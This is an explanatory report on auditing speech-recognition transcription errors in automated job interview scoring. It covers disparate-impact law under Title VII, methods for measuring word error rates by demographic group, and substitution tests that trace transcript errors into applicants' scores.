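The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the government pushes employers to discriminate if unequal results are enough for liability. The Office reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so employers will protect themselves by managing the racial balance of their results. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven violated Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and it sets three conditions.

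To establish causation, a claimant must show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The claimant must allege specific facts showing this at the start of a lawsuit and prove them later. The Office relies on *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court refused to infer discrimination at an Alaskan salmon cannery merely because white workers held most of the better jobs and nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs. The Office faults the Guidelines' instruction to evaluate components because it makes the employer find the cause.

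This condition makes evidence about upstream components more valuable. The more causal proof a court demands, the more a claimant needs something like a substitution test. An employer can use the same test to show that its ASR service did not cause the adverse impact.

The Office considers the Guidelines' documentation requirements for validation far too demanding, counting between 19 and 34 "essential" ones for each type of study. It would require an employer to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It also presumes that common procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job related. The opinion does not discuss automated scoring, so it is unclear whether that presumption would extend to an interview score based on faulty transcripts.

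Finally, the claimant must prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. An alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable is not enough. A more accurate ASR service at the same price might qualify, but a more expensive one probably would not, however many transcripts it corrected. Under the Guidelines, by contrast, the employer should look for alternatives as part of a validity study.

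### Objections to the opinion

The opinion has critics on both sides. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends disparate impact as one of the few existing tools for holding employers to account when automated systems violate workers' rights. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that the law judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. That standard describes the problem with transcription errors well, since they can lower a score without anyone intending it. A rule aimed only at likely intentional discrimination would miss most of them.

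Morenoff (2026) criticizes the Office from the opposite side in a law journal article, praising its constitutional analysis but arguing that it fails to reconcile the text of Title VII with any disparate-impact liability.

The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the statute and the case law. Title VII requires employers to show that a practice is job related, and presuming that common procedures are job related removes much of that burden. The statute also defines "alternative employment practice" by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* on cost, although the wording comes from a 1988 opinion that lacked a majority.

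*Teal* is a bigger difficulty. The Court held that an exam that has a disparate impact and isn't related to the job is "used to discriminate" whether or not anyone intended that effect. The Office doesn't cite *Teal*, but it does discuss *Griggs*. The lower courts in *Griggs* had found no discriminatory purpose, and the Office responds that there was at least a serious risk of one.

Still, employers and claimants have reason to take the opinion seriously as a forecast of how the Supreme Court may rule. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), as the Office describes it, the Court read the Voting Rights Act's ban on discriminatory results to cover only circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. If the Court applied the same reasoning to Title VII, it might narrow or overrule *Teal*.

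### Who has to follow it

The opinion shapes what the EEOC does, but it does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers. Judges will keep applying the statute and precedents such as *Griggs* and *Teal* unless Congress or the Supreme Court changes them. Rescinding the Guidelines would not change that, though it would remove a text that lawyers on both sides have used for decades.

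Private claimants can still sue. Crowell & Moring expect the EEOC to stop investigating most disparate impact complaints and to immediately issue right-to-sue letters, which let the applicant go to court. Without an investigation, the applicant has to find out at their own expense what happened inside a vendor's system, and may never learn that the transcript was wrong. States can also enforce their own discrimination laws, whatever the EEOC decides.

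The opinion does give employers a reason to be careful about how they respond to an audit. The Office argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it in order to alter the racial balance. Title VII also prohibits adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, or national origin. An employer that replaces an inaccurate ASR service for every applicant is in a much stronger legal position than one that adds points to the scores of one national-origin group. An employer that replaces the service should record the errors as its reason.

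### Which units to test

A practical rule is to calculate selection rates at every point where an application can stop, and run a substitution test on every tool that could change the result at that point. Because of *Teal*, the auditor should do this even if the final hiring rates show no adverse impact. If two tools can't be separated, the auditor can test them as one unit and record why. This approach works whether or not a court would call the ASR service an employment practice.

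In the invented example, the score cutoff is the only such point, so the auditor calculates the impact ratio there and runs the substitution test on the ASR service.

The four-fifths calculation remains useful even if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines. It is a simple way to compare stages, hiring rounds and software versions, and it uses records an employer should already have. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that employers increasingly use workforce data to assess adverse impact and test AI systems, despite the change in federal policy.

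But 0.8 is a crude threshold. In *Teal*, five more passes among the 48 Black candidates would have raised the exam's ratio to 0.81, but the white pass rate would still have been 15 percentage points higher. Under the Guidelines, a ratio of 0.8 or higher can still count as adverse impact if the difference in selection rates is both statistically and practically significant.

At a stage that most people pass, even a large relative difference in failure rates has little effect on the impact ratio. Suppose unusable transcripts stop 2% of applicants in one group and 8% in another. The impact ratio is 0.92 divided by 0.98, or 0.94, well above the threshold, even though applicants in the second group are four times as likely to be stopped. For failures of this kind, the auditor should also compare the failure rates.

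## Measuring transcription errors by group

To find out how many words an ASR service gets wrong, an auditor compares its transcripts with careful human transcripts of the same recordings. The work has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real interviews from each group.
2. Have people transcribe the recordings without seeing the automatic text.
3. Put both texts in the same format.
4. Align them word by word and count the errors.
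5. Calculate an error rate for each speaker and compare the groups.

A supplier's published error rate is a poor substitute for measuring errors by group, because it depends heavily on the recordings used. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on seven collections of English speech. One of the models, OpenAI's Whisper-large, got 2.8% of words wrong when people read sentences in controlled conditions and 13.9% when English learners took formal speaking tests.

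### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from real interviews because speech read aloud is easier to transcribe. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company-built systems and three of their own. All twelve made more errors when people talked to a machine than when they read aloud.

The auditor should stratify the sample by dividing applicants into groups and drawing at random within each one. In the invented example, a draw from the 500 applicants with other first languages might include only two or three speakers of a less common language, so the auditor should draw extra speakers from any language group that needs its own result. Some groups should also combine characteristics, such as gender and dialect. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison of four US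 dialects in which ASR did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. Separate averages for women and for speakers of minority dialects could hide that result.

The sample should also include interviews with failed transcripts. Leaving them out removes the worst cases and understates the error rate for whichever group has more of them. An empty transcript counts as the deletion of every word.

The auditor should listen to these recordings, because the ASR service may not be at fault. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), a study of how Australian employers use AI hiring systems, describes a 2020 audit that led HireVue to compare its rates of unscorable answers by ethnicity. HireVue found that minority candidates gave a disproportionate share of very short answers, such as "I don't know", which a better ASR service would not have made scorable.

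The independent units in the sample are speakers, not words. The accent, microphone or room that causes one of a speaker's errors is likely to cause others, so a thousand words from one person provide much less information about a group than a thousand words from fifty people.

In an invented example, speakers' true error rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Twenty speakers who each give five answers of about 260 words supply 26,000 words. An auditor who treats the words as independent will calculate a standard error (roughly, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 0.2 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 1.8. Transcribing one answer from each of 100 speakers costs about the same and reduces the standard error to about 0.8. The auditor will still need some complete interviews, because the later substitution test requires every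 answer that contributes to a score.

Resampling gives a margin of error for the gap between two groups. The auditor draws speakers from each group at random, with replacement, until the new samples are as large as the originals, and then recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval to report. An auditor who compares twenty language groups with native speakers at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, even if no real differences exist. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction for this problem.

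### Making the reference transcripts

Transcribers should work from the audio alone. Correcting the automatic transcript is quicker than starting afresh, but it biases the audit in the ASR service's favor. A transcriber who has just read "I rooted the orders" is more likely to hear "rooted" even if the speaker said "routed", and the error then goes uncounted.

People also make transcription errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) cites a study of professional transcripts of telephone calls, each checked by a second person. They differed from the official reference transcripts by 5.9% on one set of calls and 11.3% on another. People made the reference transcripts too, so nobody can be sure which version was right. HireVue estimates human error at 5–10%, about the same as the rate it reports for its ASR supplier. At that level, mistakes in human reference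 transcripts can account for a good part of the measured ASR error, and transcribers probably make more mistakes with unfamiliar accents.

A sensible safeguard is to have two people transcribe each recording independently, at least one of them familiar with the speaker's accent, and a third person settle any differences. They should mark unintelligible passages instead of guessing. The auditor should report how often the first two transcribers disagreed in each group. If they disagreed much more about one group's recordings, some of the apparent gap in ASR error rates may come from errors in the reference transcripts.

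Transcribers should also preserve the grammar of a speaker's dialect but use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation. African American English regularly omits "is" and "are" in some sentences, such as "She happy", as Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. If a transcriber "corrects" this to "She is happy", an accurate automatic transcript will look wrong. Many speakers of African American English and other varieties pronounce "test" as "tes'", but the reference transcript should still spell it "test".

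### Counting the errors

Before comparing the texts, the auditor normalizes them by removing differences that don't matter. Roll and Graham converted everything to lowercase, replaced hyphens with spaces and deleted all other characters except letters, apostrophes and spaces. But deleting digits can create false errors. If the ASR service writes "20" and the reference has "twenty", the "20" is deleted and counted as a missing word. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by converting numerals to words.

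The auditor also needs to decide how to treat hesitations such as "um" and repeated words. Many ASR services omit them to make the text easier to read. McGuire points out that people hesitate when they struggle to plan what to say, so hesitations are common in a second language. If the reference transcript keeps every "um", these omissions will count as errors, and second-language speakers' error rates will rise the most. The auditor can calculate the error rate with and without hesitations, but the rate without them better measures lost content.

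Software then aligns the two texts in the way that produces the fewest errors. Each word in the reference is a hit (*H*), a substitution (*S*) or a deletion (*D*), and each extra word in the automatic transcript is an insertion (*I*). Word error rate (WER) divides the errors by the number of words in the reference:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / (*S* + *D* + *H*).

Match error rate (MER) adds the insertions to the denominator:

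MER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / (*S* + *D* + *H* + *I*).

The applicant said "I rerouted the orders and retrained two colleagues", which is eight words. The transcript has "rooted" for "rerouted", "trained" for "retrained" and an extra "we". With two substitutions, one insertion and six hits, WER is 3/8, or 0.375, and MER is 3/9, or 0.333.

MER can't exceed 100%, because its denominator includes every error in the numerator. WER has no upper limit, because insertions add to its numerator but not its denominator. McGuire quotes an example from a 2004 paper by Morris and colleagues, in which one system outputs one wrong word for every word spoken and another outputs two wrong words for each. Both transcripts are useless and both have an MER of 100%, but WER is 100% for the first and 200% for the second.

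The difference matters when an auditor averages across speakers. Suppose an applicant says only "I don't know" and the ASR service transcribes it correctly but adds twelve words. The transcript's WER is 12/3, or 4.0. If 99 other speakers each have a WER of 0.10, this one transcript raises the group's average to about 0.14. Its MER is 12/15, or 0.8, which would raise an average of 0.10 to only 0.107. WER is still worth reporting because suppliers use it, but MER is safer for averages when a service sometimes invents text.

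The auditor should calculate each speaker's error rate before averaging, as Zhang and colleagues did. If one applicant has 10 errors in 400 words and another has 20 in 100, the pooled rate is 30/500, or 6%, but the average of their individual rates is 11.25%. The pooled rate gives more weight to applicants who speak more, whereas an employer makes one decision about each person. The share of speakers with a very high error rate, perhaps above 25%, is also useful, because a reasonable average can hide a few very poor transcripts.

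### Errors that change the meaning

WER weights all word errors equally. Suppose an applicant says the seven-word sentence "Um I did not miss a deadline". Omitting either "um" or "not" from the transcript gives a WER of 1/7, or about 0.14, but omitting "not" reverses the applicant's meaning.

In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue that speech AI metrics "measure the wrong constructs". WER is at least a poor measure of whether a transcript keeps the evidence in an interview answer, which is what matters here. The auditor can measure much of what WER misses with a few extra counts for each group.

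| Count | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Deletions, and the longest run of them | Missing evidence, or an answer cut short |
| Insertions, especially during silence | Invented text |
| Errors in a fixed list of job terms | Lost skills, tools and qualifications |
| Sentences whose meaning changed | Lost negatives, wrong numbers, reversed roles |

Long runs of deletions can result from pauses rather than accent. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, explain that speech software often relies on assumptions about how long people pause. If someone pauses in mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, the software may treat the answer as finished, even if it has recognized every word up to that point.

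The auditor should draw the list of job terms from the job description and finalize it before looking at any transcripts. The list might include "forklift" and "inventory" for a warehouse job, or the names of common drugs for a nursing job. Lin and colleagues report that medical dictation software makes more errors with accented speech, and that errors in dictated notes include wrong drug names and doses. A service could have a low overall WER and still get the most relevant words in a nurse's speech wrong.

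Automatic measures of meaning usually turn each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and calculate how far apart the two vectors are:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

where **a** represents the reference sentence and **b** the automatic one. The distance is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. This can help an auditor sort thousands of sentences, but sentences with and without "not" often have very similar vectors, so it can miss the kind of error in the deadline example. A more reliable method is to show people pairs of sentences, without the speaker's group, and ask whether an employer would learn something different from the second one.

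### Separating accent from microphone and vocabulary

A gap in WER between two groups may come from their equipment rather than from how well the ASR service handles their accents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that WER is 8% with a headset and 16% with a phone, whatever the speaker's accent. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other use headsets, the groups' average rates are 9.6% and 12.8%, and the difference is due entirely to equipment.

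To check for this, the auditor can compare speakers who used the same type of device and had similar background noise. Any remaining gap is more likely to come from accent or vocabulary. Roll and Graham cite earlier work by Li and colleagues showing that differences in recording quality can distort studies of ASR fairness. Answer length is also worth checking, since Zhang and colleagues found higher error rates for sentences of fewer than five words.

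Matching helps to find the cause, but it shouldn't replace the original comparison. Applicants with poor microphones still get poor transcripts, and the employer still uses those transcripts. Matching can also hide a disadvantage that the pipeline itself creates. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the compression used in phone calls degrades women's speech more than men's. Matching women and men on the quality of the compressed audio would remove that disadvantage from the comparison.

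Applicants who answer the same question often use some of the same phrases, such as "I worked with my team", and the auditor can rule out vocabulary as the cause of a gap by comparing error rates on those phrases alone. Volunteers can also read a fixed passage on the same microphone, which controls for both equipment and vocabulary. A gap that remains in that test probably comes from pronunciation or rhythm.

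However, having every speaker read the same passage in standard English does not capture the effect of differences in grammar. Mojarad and Tang found that leaving out "is" or "are" had a larger effect on an utterance's WER than reducing "test" to "tes'".

### Race and dialect

The best-known study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the study attributed it mainly to how the systems processed sound. The companies have changed their systems a great deal since then, so an auditor shouldn't use these figures to describe a current product.

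HireVue's 2025 statement reports much lower rates. In HireVue's own tests, its transcription supplier, Rev AI, had WERs between 7% and 10% across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, while other services had rates between 15% and 30%. Rev AI's gap between groups was therefore at most 3 percentage points, compared with 16 in the 2020 study. This suggests that the racial gap has narrowed, at least for this service. But HireVue doesn't say which group had which rate or how many people it tested, and the two studies used different recordings.

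Mojarad and Tang describe an independent 2026 study by Metzger and colleagues that tested 16 transcription systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. The study found that the gap in errors between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

Mojarad and Tang's own study offers a possible reason. They ran five models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers and examined two features of the dialect, the missing "is" or "are" and the shortened ending in "tes'" for "test". Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they didn't consistently reduce the extra errors associated with either feature. An employer that switches to a better model may therefore lower its average WER without eliminating the extra errors associated with dialect. Nearly half the speakers were recorded in the 1960s, though, so these effects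 may differ in size for today's job applicants.

### First language and accent

According to Lin and colleagues, Hickman and colleagues found that commercial ASR makes more errors with second-language speakers when it transcribes interviews for automatic scoring. This is the most relevant setting, though the size of the gap will depend on the service and the applicants.

Roll and Graham provide a cleaner comparison because part of their data consists of recordings of people from around the world reading the same English paragraph. The identical text rules out vocabulary as a cause, although the recordings may still differ in quality. The table shows WERs for three sizes of Whisper and for NVIDIA's Canary-1B.

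| Model | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Whisper-small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Whisper-large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |
| Canary-1B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.2 points | 5.0 |

Roll and Graham emphasize the ratio and correctly conclude that the relative gap widens as models improve, but the gap in percentage points more than halves between the smallest and largest Whisper models. For an interview, the percentage-point gap seems more important, because a score depends on how many words the service gets wrong and which ones. By that measure, non-native speakers gained more from the larger model than native speakers, though they still had over four times as many errors.

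"Non-native" also covers very different groups. With Canary-1B, the average WER was about 10% for speakers of tonal languages, such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress patterns more like those of English. Some non-native groups do better than average, as in the Fair-speech recordings.

The vendor figures by country come from a 2022 HireVue statement that Sheard examined. HireVue reported an average WER below 10% for English speakers in the United States and between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, depending on their country of origin, with the highest rate for speakers from China. In a 260-word answer, a 22% rate would mean about 57 errors, compared with 26 at 10%. HireVue defended its choice of supplier by pointing out that the rate for Chinese speakers could be as high as 45% with other services. That is a good reason to prefer the supplier,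 but it doesn't reduce the gap between groups of applicants.

According to Sheard, HireVue named no other country in the 2022 figures. In its 2025 statement, HireVue said that it had compared native and non-native speakers and that Rev AI again did better than the alternatives, but it gave no rates for either group. A customer therefore can't tell from the two statements whether the gap has narrowed. Two of the recruiters Sheard interviewed had asked their vendors whether accents put candidates at a disadvantage. The vendors reassured them but supplied no evidence.

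McGuire's results for Rev AI look much better than HireVue's. Rev AI was the most accurate of five services on spontaneous speech by 22 people with six different first languages, with an average MER of 0.063. The recordings may explain much of the difference. McGuire used laboratory recordings of people retelling a simple story about two mixed-up suitcases, whereas job applicants talk about their own work on their own equipment. Rev AI may also have improved since HireVue's tests. McGuire's recordings included no native speakers, so they can't show whether a gap remains, and with at most four speakers per language, they provide little evidence about any one language.

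Proficiency in the language may matter more than accent. In the Dutch tests, Zhang and colleagues found that proficiency generally affected accuracy more than gender or regional accent did. None of the non-native adults was above an intermediate level, so the gap could be smaller among applicants who already work in the language.

Zhang and colleagues also found that companies' updates didn't always improve accuracy or reduce gaps between groups. An auditor should repeat the measurement on the same recordings whenever the supplier changes the version.

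### Speech disabilities

Zhang and colleagues also tested their twelve systems on a 35-year-old Dutch man with severe dysarthria, a condition in which the muscles used for speech are hard to control. Every system made far more errors on his speech than on the other speakers' speech. Google's Chirp 2 had the lowest WER of the twelve for speakers without dysarthria and the highest for him, largely because it inserted text he had never said. An employer that chose a service by its average accuracy would therefore have picked the worst one for this man. Whisper-large-V3 transcribed his speech best, but still poorly.

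One speaker isn't enough to establish how common such failures are. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that also found invented text when Whisper transcribed people with aphasia, a language disorder. Lin and colleagues report that voice assistants often fail badly for people who stutter. These conditions affect speech in different ways, so a service that transcribes stuttered speech well may still fail on speech affected by dysarthria.

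A random sample of applicants will rarely include enough people with any one speech disability to estimate an error rate, and many applicants will not disclose a disability. The auditor can instead pay people with a range of speech disabilities to answer the employer's actual questions. The auditor should report each person's results separately, including the WER, the amount of invented text and whether the system produced a usable transcript. Disability law can protect an individual applicant even without a group average, so one unusable transcript is enough reason to check that the employer offers another way to answer.

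## Tracing transcription errors into interview scores

An ASR service can make more errors for one group without lowering that group's scores. To find out how the errors affect scores, an auditor runs a *substitution test*, in which the same scoring model evaluates each answer twice, once from the automatic transcript and once from the reference transcript. Only the transcript changes, so a difference between an applicant's two scores should come from it.

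### Running the test

1. Fix the version and settings of the scoring model that the employer used for these applicants.
2. Rescore the stored automatic transcripts and check the results against the scores on file.
3. Put the reference transcripts in the same style as the automatic ones.
4. Score the reference transcripts with the same model.
5. Subtract each applicant's reference score from their automatic score.
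6. Compare these changes between groups.

The vendor will usually have to score the transcripts, because it holds the model. The auditor can send both sets under random codes, without revealing who belongs to which group.

Step 2 shows whether the model has changed since the interviews and whether it gives the same text the same score every time. A regression does, but a language model may not. If the scores vary, the auditor should score each transcript several times and use the average. Otherwise the model's randomness will look like an effect of transcription.

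Step 3 is easy to overlook. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) point out that common accuracy measures mix real errors with differences in style, such as whether a transcript is verbatim. A substitution test can mix them too. If the reference transcript keeps every "um" that the ASR service omits, swapping it in changes the style as well as correcting errors, especially for second-language speakers.

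The safest method is to start from the automatic transcript and correct only the words that the independent reference shows are wrong. For the applicant who "rerouted the orders and retrained two colleagues", this restores "rerouted" and "retrained", removes the extra "we", and leaves the punctuation unchanged.

Applicants with unusable transcripts have no automatic score to subtract from. The auditor should count these applicants separately by group and report the scores their reference transcripts would have received.

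### Shift, noise and rank

For each applicant, the change is

*c* = score from automatic transcript − score from reference transcript.

If *c̄*₁ and *c̄*₂ are the average changes in two groups, then

*c̄*₁ − *c̄*₂ = gap in automatic scores − gap in reference scores.

This is the effect of transcription on the gap between the groups. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the reference scores puts it on the same scale as *d*.

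But the average can hide a lot. Suppose five applicants have reference scores of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. The table shows three hypothetical ways errors could change these scores.

| Pattern | Automatic scores, in the same order | Average change | Standard deviation of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.8, 2.3, 2.8, 3.3, 3.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Noise | 2.3, 2.1, 3.1, 3.8, 3.7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Compression | 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 | 0 | 0.14 |

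A shift keeps the order within the group, but each applicant can fall behind people in the other group who gave slightly worse answers. Noise changes the order within the group but not the average, so the first applicant overtakes the second, and the fourth overtakes the fifth.

Compression pulls scores toward the middle, raising those of the weakest applicants and lowering those of the strongest. This could happen if transcription errors destroy evidence and the model defaults to a typical score. An employer that selects only the top scorers would then miss good applicants from the group with worse transcripts, even though that group's average score hasn't changed.

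The auditor should therefore report the average change, the standard deviation of the changes and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The rank correlation is 1 if the order is identical and 0.8 in the noise example, so a figure that sounds high can still mean that several people have changed places. If the scores are compressed, a plot of each applicant's change against their reference score will slope downward.

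Because each applicant serves as their own comparison, the test is more precise than comparing two groups' average scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 speakers in each group, the standard error of the difference in average change is 0.3 × √(2/100), or about 0.04. The standard error of the difference in average scores is about 0.14.

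Differences in accuracy between very small groups remain hard to interpret. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that the accuracy of its automated speaking scores, measured by correlation, ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across first-language groups of 4 to 20 people. It warns that groups this small can't support a guarantee of fairness. Chance alone could produce most of that range. With ten people and a true correlation of 0.7, about 95% of sample correlations would fall between 0.13 and 0.92.

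### Swapping transcripts or retraining the model

A researcher can also train a separate scoring model on each type of transcript and compare how biased the models are. This tests something different, because a model adapts to the text it is trained on. Suppose an ASR service often writes "rooted" when applicants say "rerouted". A model trained on the service's transcripts may learn that applicants with "rooted" in their transcripts tended to get good ratings and give the word some weight, while a model trained on human transcripts would have no basis for doing so.

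A vendor can use retraining to check whether a model built on automatic transcripts would be more biased than one built on human transcripts. A substitution test measures how much transcription errors change scores in the system an employer already uses. Two retrained models could show the same gap between groups and still rank many individual applicants differently.

If the deployed model was trained on automatic transcripts, some of the change in score in the substitution test may come from the different style of the human reference transcripts rather than from the corrected errors. The auditor can check by comparing both sets of scores with human ratings of the recordings. If scores from the reference transcripts agree with the ratings less well than scores from the automatic transcripts do, the model probably doesn't work well on reference transcripts.

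Updates to the ASR service can create a similar mismatch. A new version may make fewer errors but produce text unlike the scoring model's training data. After an update, the auditor should repeat the substitution test as well as the WER measurement.

### Mock interviews and a speaking test

The most relevant evidence comes from Hickman and colleagues, who transcribed two samples of mock video interviews (1,014 and 414 interviews) using one human method and four ASR methods. They compared second-language speakers of English with other interviewees, people of color (and Black interviewees separately) with white interviewees, and men with women. The commercial ASR services showed significant bias in nearly all comparisons, though its size differed between services.

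The researchers then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts. To look for measurement bias, they checked whether the models' scores tracked the observed scores equally well in each group, and whether the gap between groups was larger or smaller in the models' scores than in the observed ones. They found no meaningful bias on either measure.

This is good news for employers, but it doesn't settle the question for any particular system. The study's abstract gives no effect sizes, so an employer relying on the result should check how large a bias the study could have missed. Even a modest bias can matter near a cutoff, as it did in Booth and colleagues' mock interviews. The two measures could also miss compression, because neither the average nor the correlation changes if errors pull one group's scores evenly toward that group's average.

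*Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023) offers similar evidence from an English test taken by American schoolchildren. Amazon's ASR service got about 26% of words wrong for Vietnamese speakers in grades 9–12, compared with 16.5% for all students in those grades. When the language model BERT scored automatic transcripts, it slightly increased the biases already present in human raters' scores, but Kwako concluded that the transcription bias did not carry over into the speaking scores. The study compared BERT's scores with the raters' scores, not scores from two transcripts of the same answer, so it wasn't a substitution test.

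### Tutors whose advantage disappeared

In *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) ran a substitution test on tutors rather than job applicants and found an effect. The tutors taught mathematics online to small groups of ninth-graders. A RoBERTa-based classifier checked what they said for six productive teaching moves, such as pressing a student for an example. The tutoring organization uses the results for coaching.

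The researchers trained the classifier on human transcripts, then gave it both human and Whisper transcripts of the same speech. They matched Black and white tutors' utterances on speaker age and pronouns, utterance length and background noise. Whisper's average WER was 0.48 for Black tutors and 0.39 for white tutors. The table shows the share of utterances that contained a teaching move, first according to expert coders and then the classifier.

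| | Black tutors | White tutors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert coders | 27.1% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Classifier, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% | 3.3 points |
| Classifier, Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 points |

With Whisper's transcripts, the classifier found fewer moves for everyone, but the drop was 5.3 percentage points for Black tutors and 2.4 for white tutors. The errors removed nearly all of the Black tutors' lead, so someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the system treated the two groups alike.

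The classifier also became less accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real moves it found with the share of its detections that were right, fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for Black tutors and from 0.64 to 0.54 for white tutors.

The evidence for a racial difference is good but not conclusive. This part of the study covered only 13 Black and 13 white tutors, so a few unusual voices could have affected the result. With Whisper transcripts, the odds of a classification error were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, which was statistically significant. With human transcripts, they were 1.31 times as high, which was not. Ezema and colleagues tested the two types of transcript separately, and finding significance in only one of them doesn't establish that the two results differ. A direct test would compare the classifier's outputs for the two transcripts of each utterance.

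### Why the results differ

| | Hickman and colleagues | Kwako | Ezema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Mock interviewees | Schoolchildren learning English | Mathematics tutors |
| Text scored | Interview answers | Answers of about 24 seconds | Utterances of about 3.5 seconds |
| Scoring model learned from | The type of transcript it scored | Automatic transcripts | Human transcripts |
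| Did errors bias the scores? | Not meaningfully | No | Yes |

Length is the obvious explanation, but two findings count against it. At a conversational pace, 3.5 seconds of speech is about nine words, so one error can remove the only sign of a teaching move. In a 260-word interview answer, most errors probably fall on words that matter little, and some of the others cancel out. But Kwako found no bias from transcription in answers that averaged only 37 words in the upper grades. Averaging also can't remove errors in the same direction, and the loss remained in the tutors' rates even though they cover thousands of utterances.

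How the classifier labeled each utterance may matter more than length. It assigned one of six moves or "none", and about three-quarters of utterances were "none". A garbled question was probably labeled "none" too, so transcription errors would mostly remove detections rather than add them. A regression that scores a whole answer has no such default. This is conjecture, but it fits the fall in detections for both groups.

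There is better support for the related idea that transcription errors do more damage when single words count. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) compares scores from human and automatic transcripts of a cognitive test that includes naming and recalling objects. In one part of the test, the least impaired people spoke faster and the ASR system transcribed their speech less accurately, so their automatic scores agreed less well with experts' scores. Healthier people also recalled more objects, so transcription errors could remove more correct answers from their scores. An interview question about which machines an applicant can operate is closer to this test than a question about teamwork is.

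Audio quality is another plausible cause, but none of the three studies tests this explanation. Whisper's error rates for the tutors were several times the 7–10% that HireVue reports for its supplier. Short utterances account for part of that difference, because one wrong word in a three-word utterance gives a WER of 33%. An auditor could check the effect of audio quality by repeating the substitution test on only the clearest recordings.

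Differences in training data also fit the pattern. In both studies that found no bias from transcription, the scoring model was trained on the kind of transcript it later scored, while Ezema and colleagues' classifier was not. But training can't be the whole explanation, because when they retrained the classifier on both kinds of transcript, switching from human to Whisper text still lowered F1 by 0.15 for Black tutors and 0.09 for white tutors.

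To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by scoring the same interviews both sentence by sentence and as a whole. Until someone does, the null results seem most likely to carry over to systems with long answers, clear audio and a scoring model trained on the same ASR service's transcripts. An employer whose system differs in any of these ways has more reason to expect an effect.

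### Language models as scorers

Selection research already includes automated scoring of transcribed audio answers, as in Amazon's *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*. Large language models might be less affected by transcription errors than older scoring models because they can use context. For example, given "I rooted the orders" in an answer about a supply problem, a model may infer what the applicant said.

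The most useful test comes from mental health screening. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) took recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing their lives during lockdown. Three fairly small language models estimated each person's anxiety and depression on scales from 0 to 21, using a human transcript and three Whisper transcripts with WERs between 8.6% and 10.1%.

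| Scoring model | Average size of the change, in points | Rank correlation with scores from human transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.49–1.00 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.45–2.06 | 0.57–0.68 |

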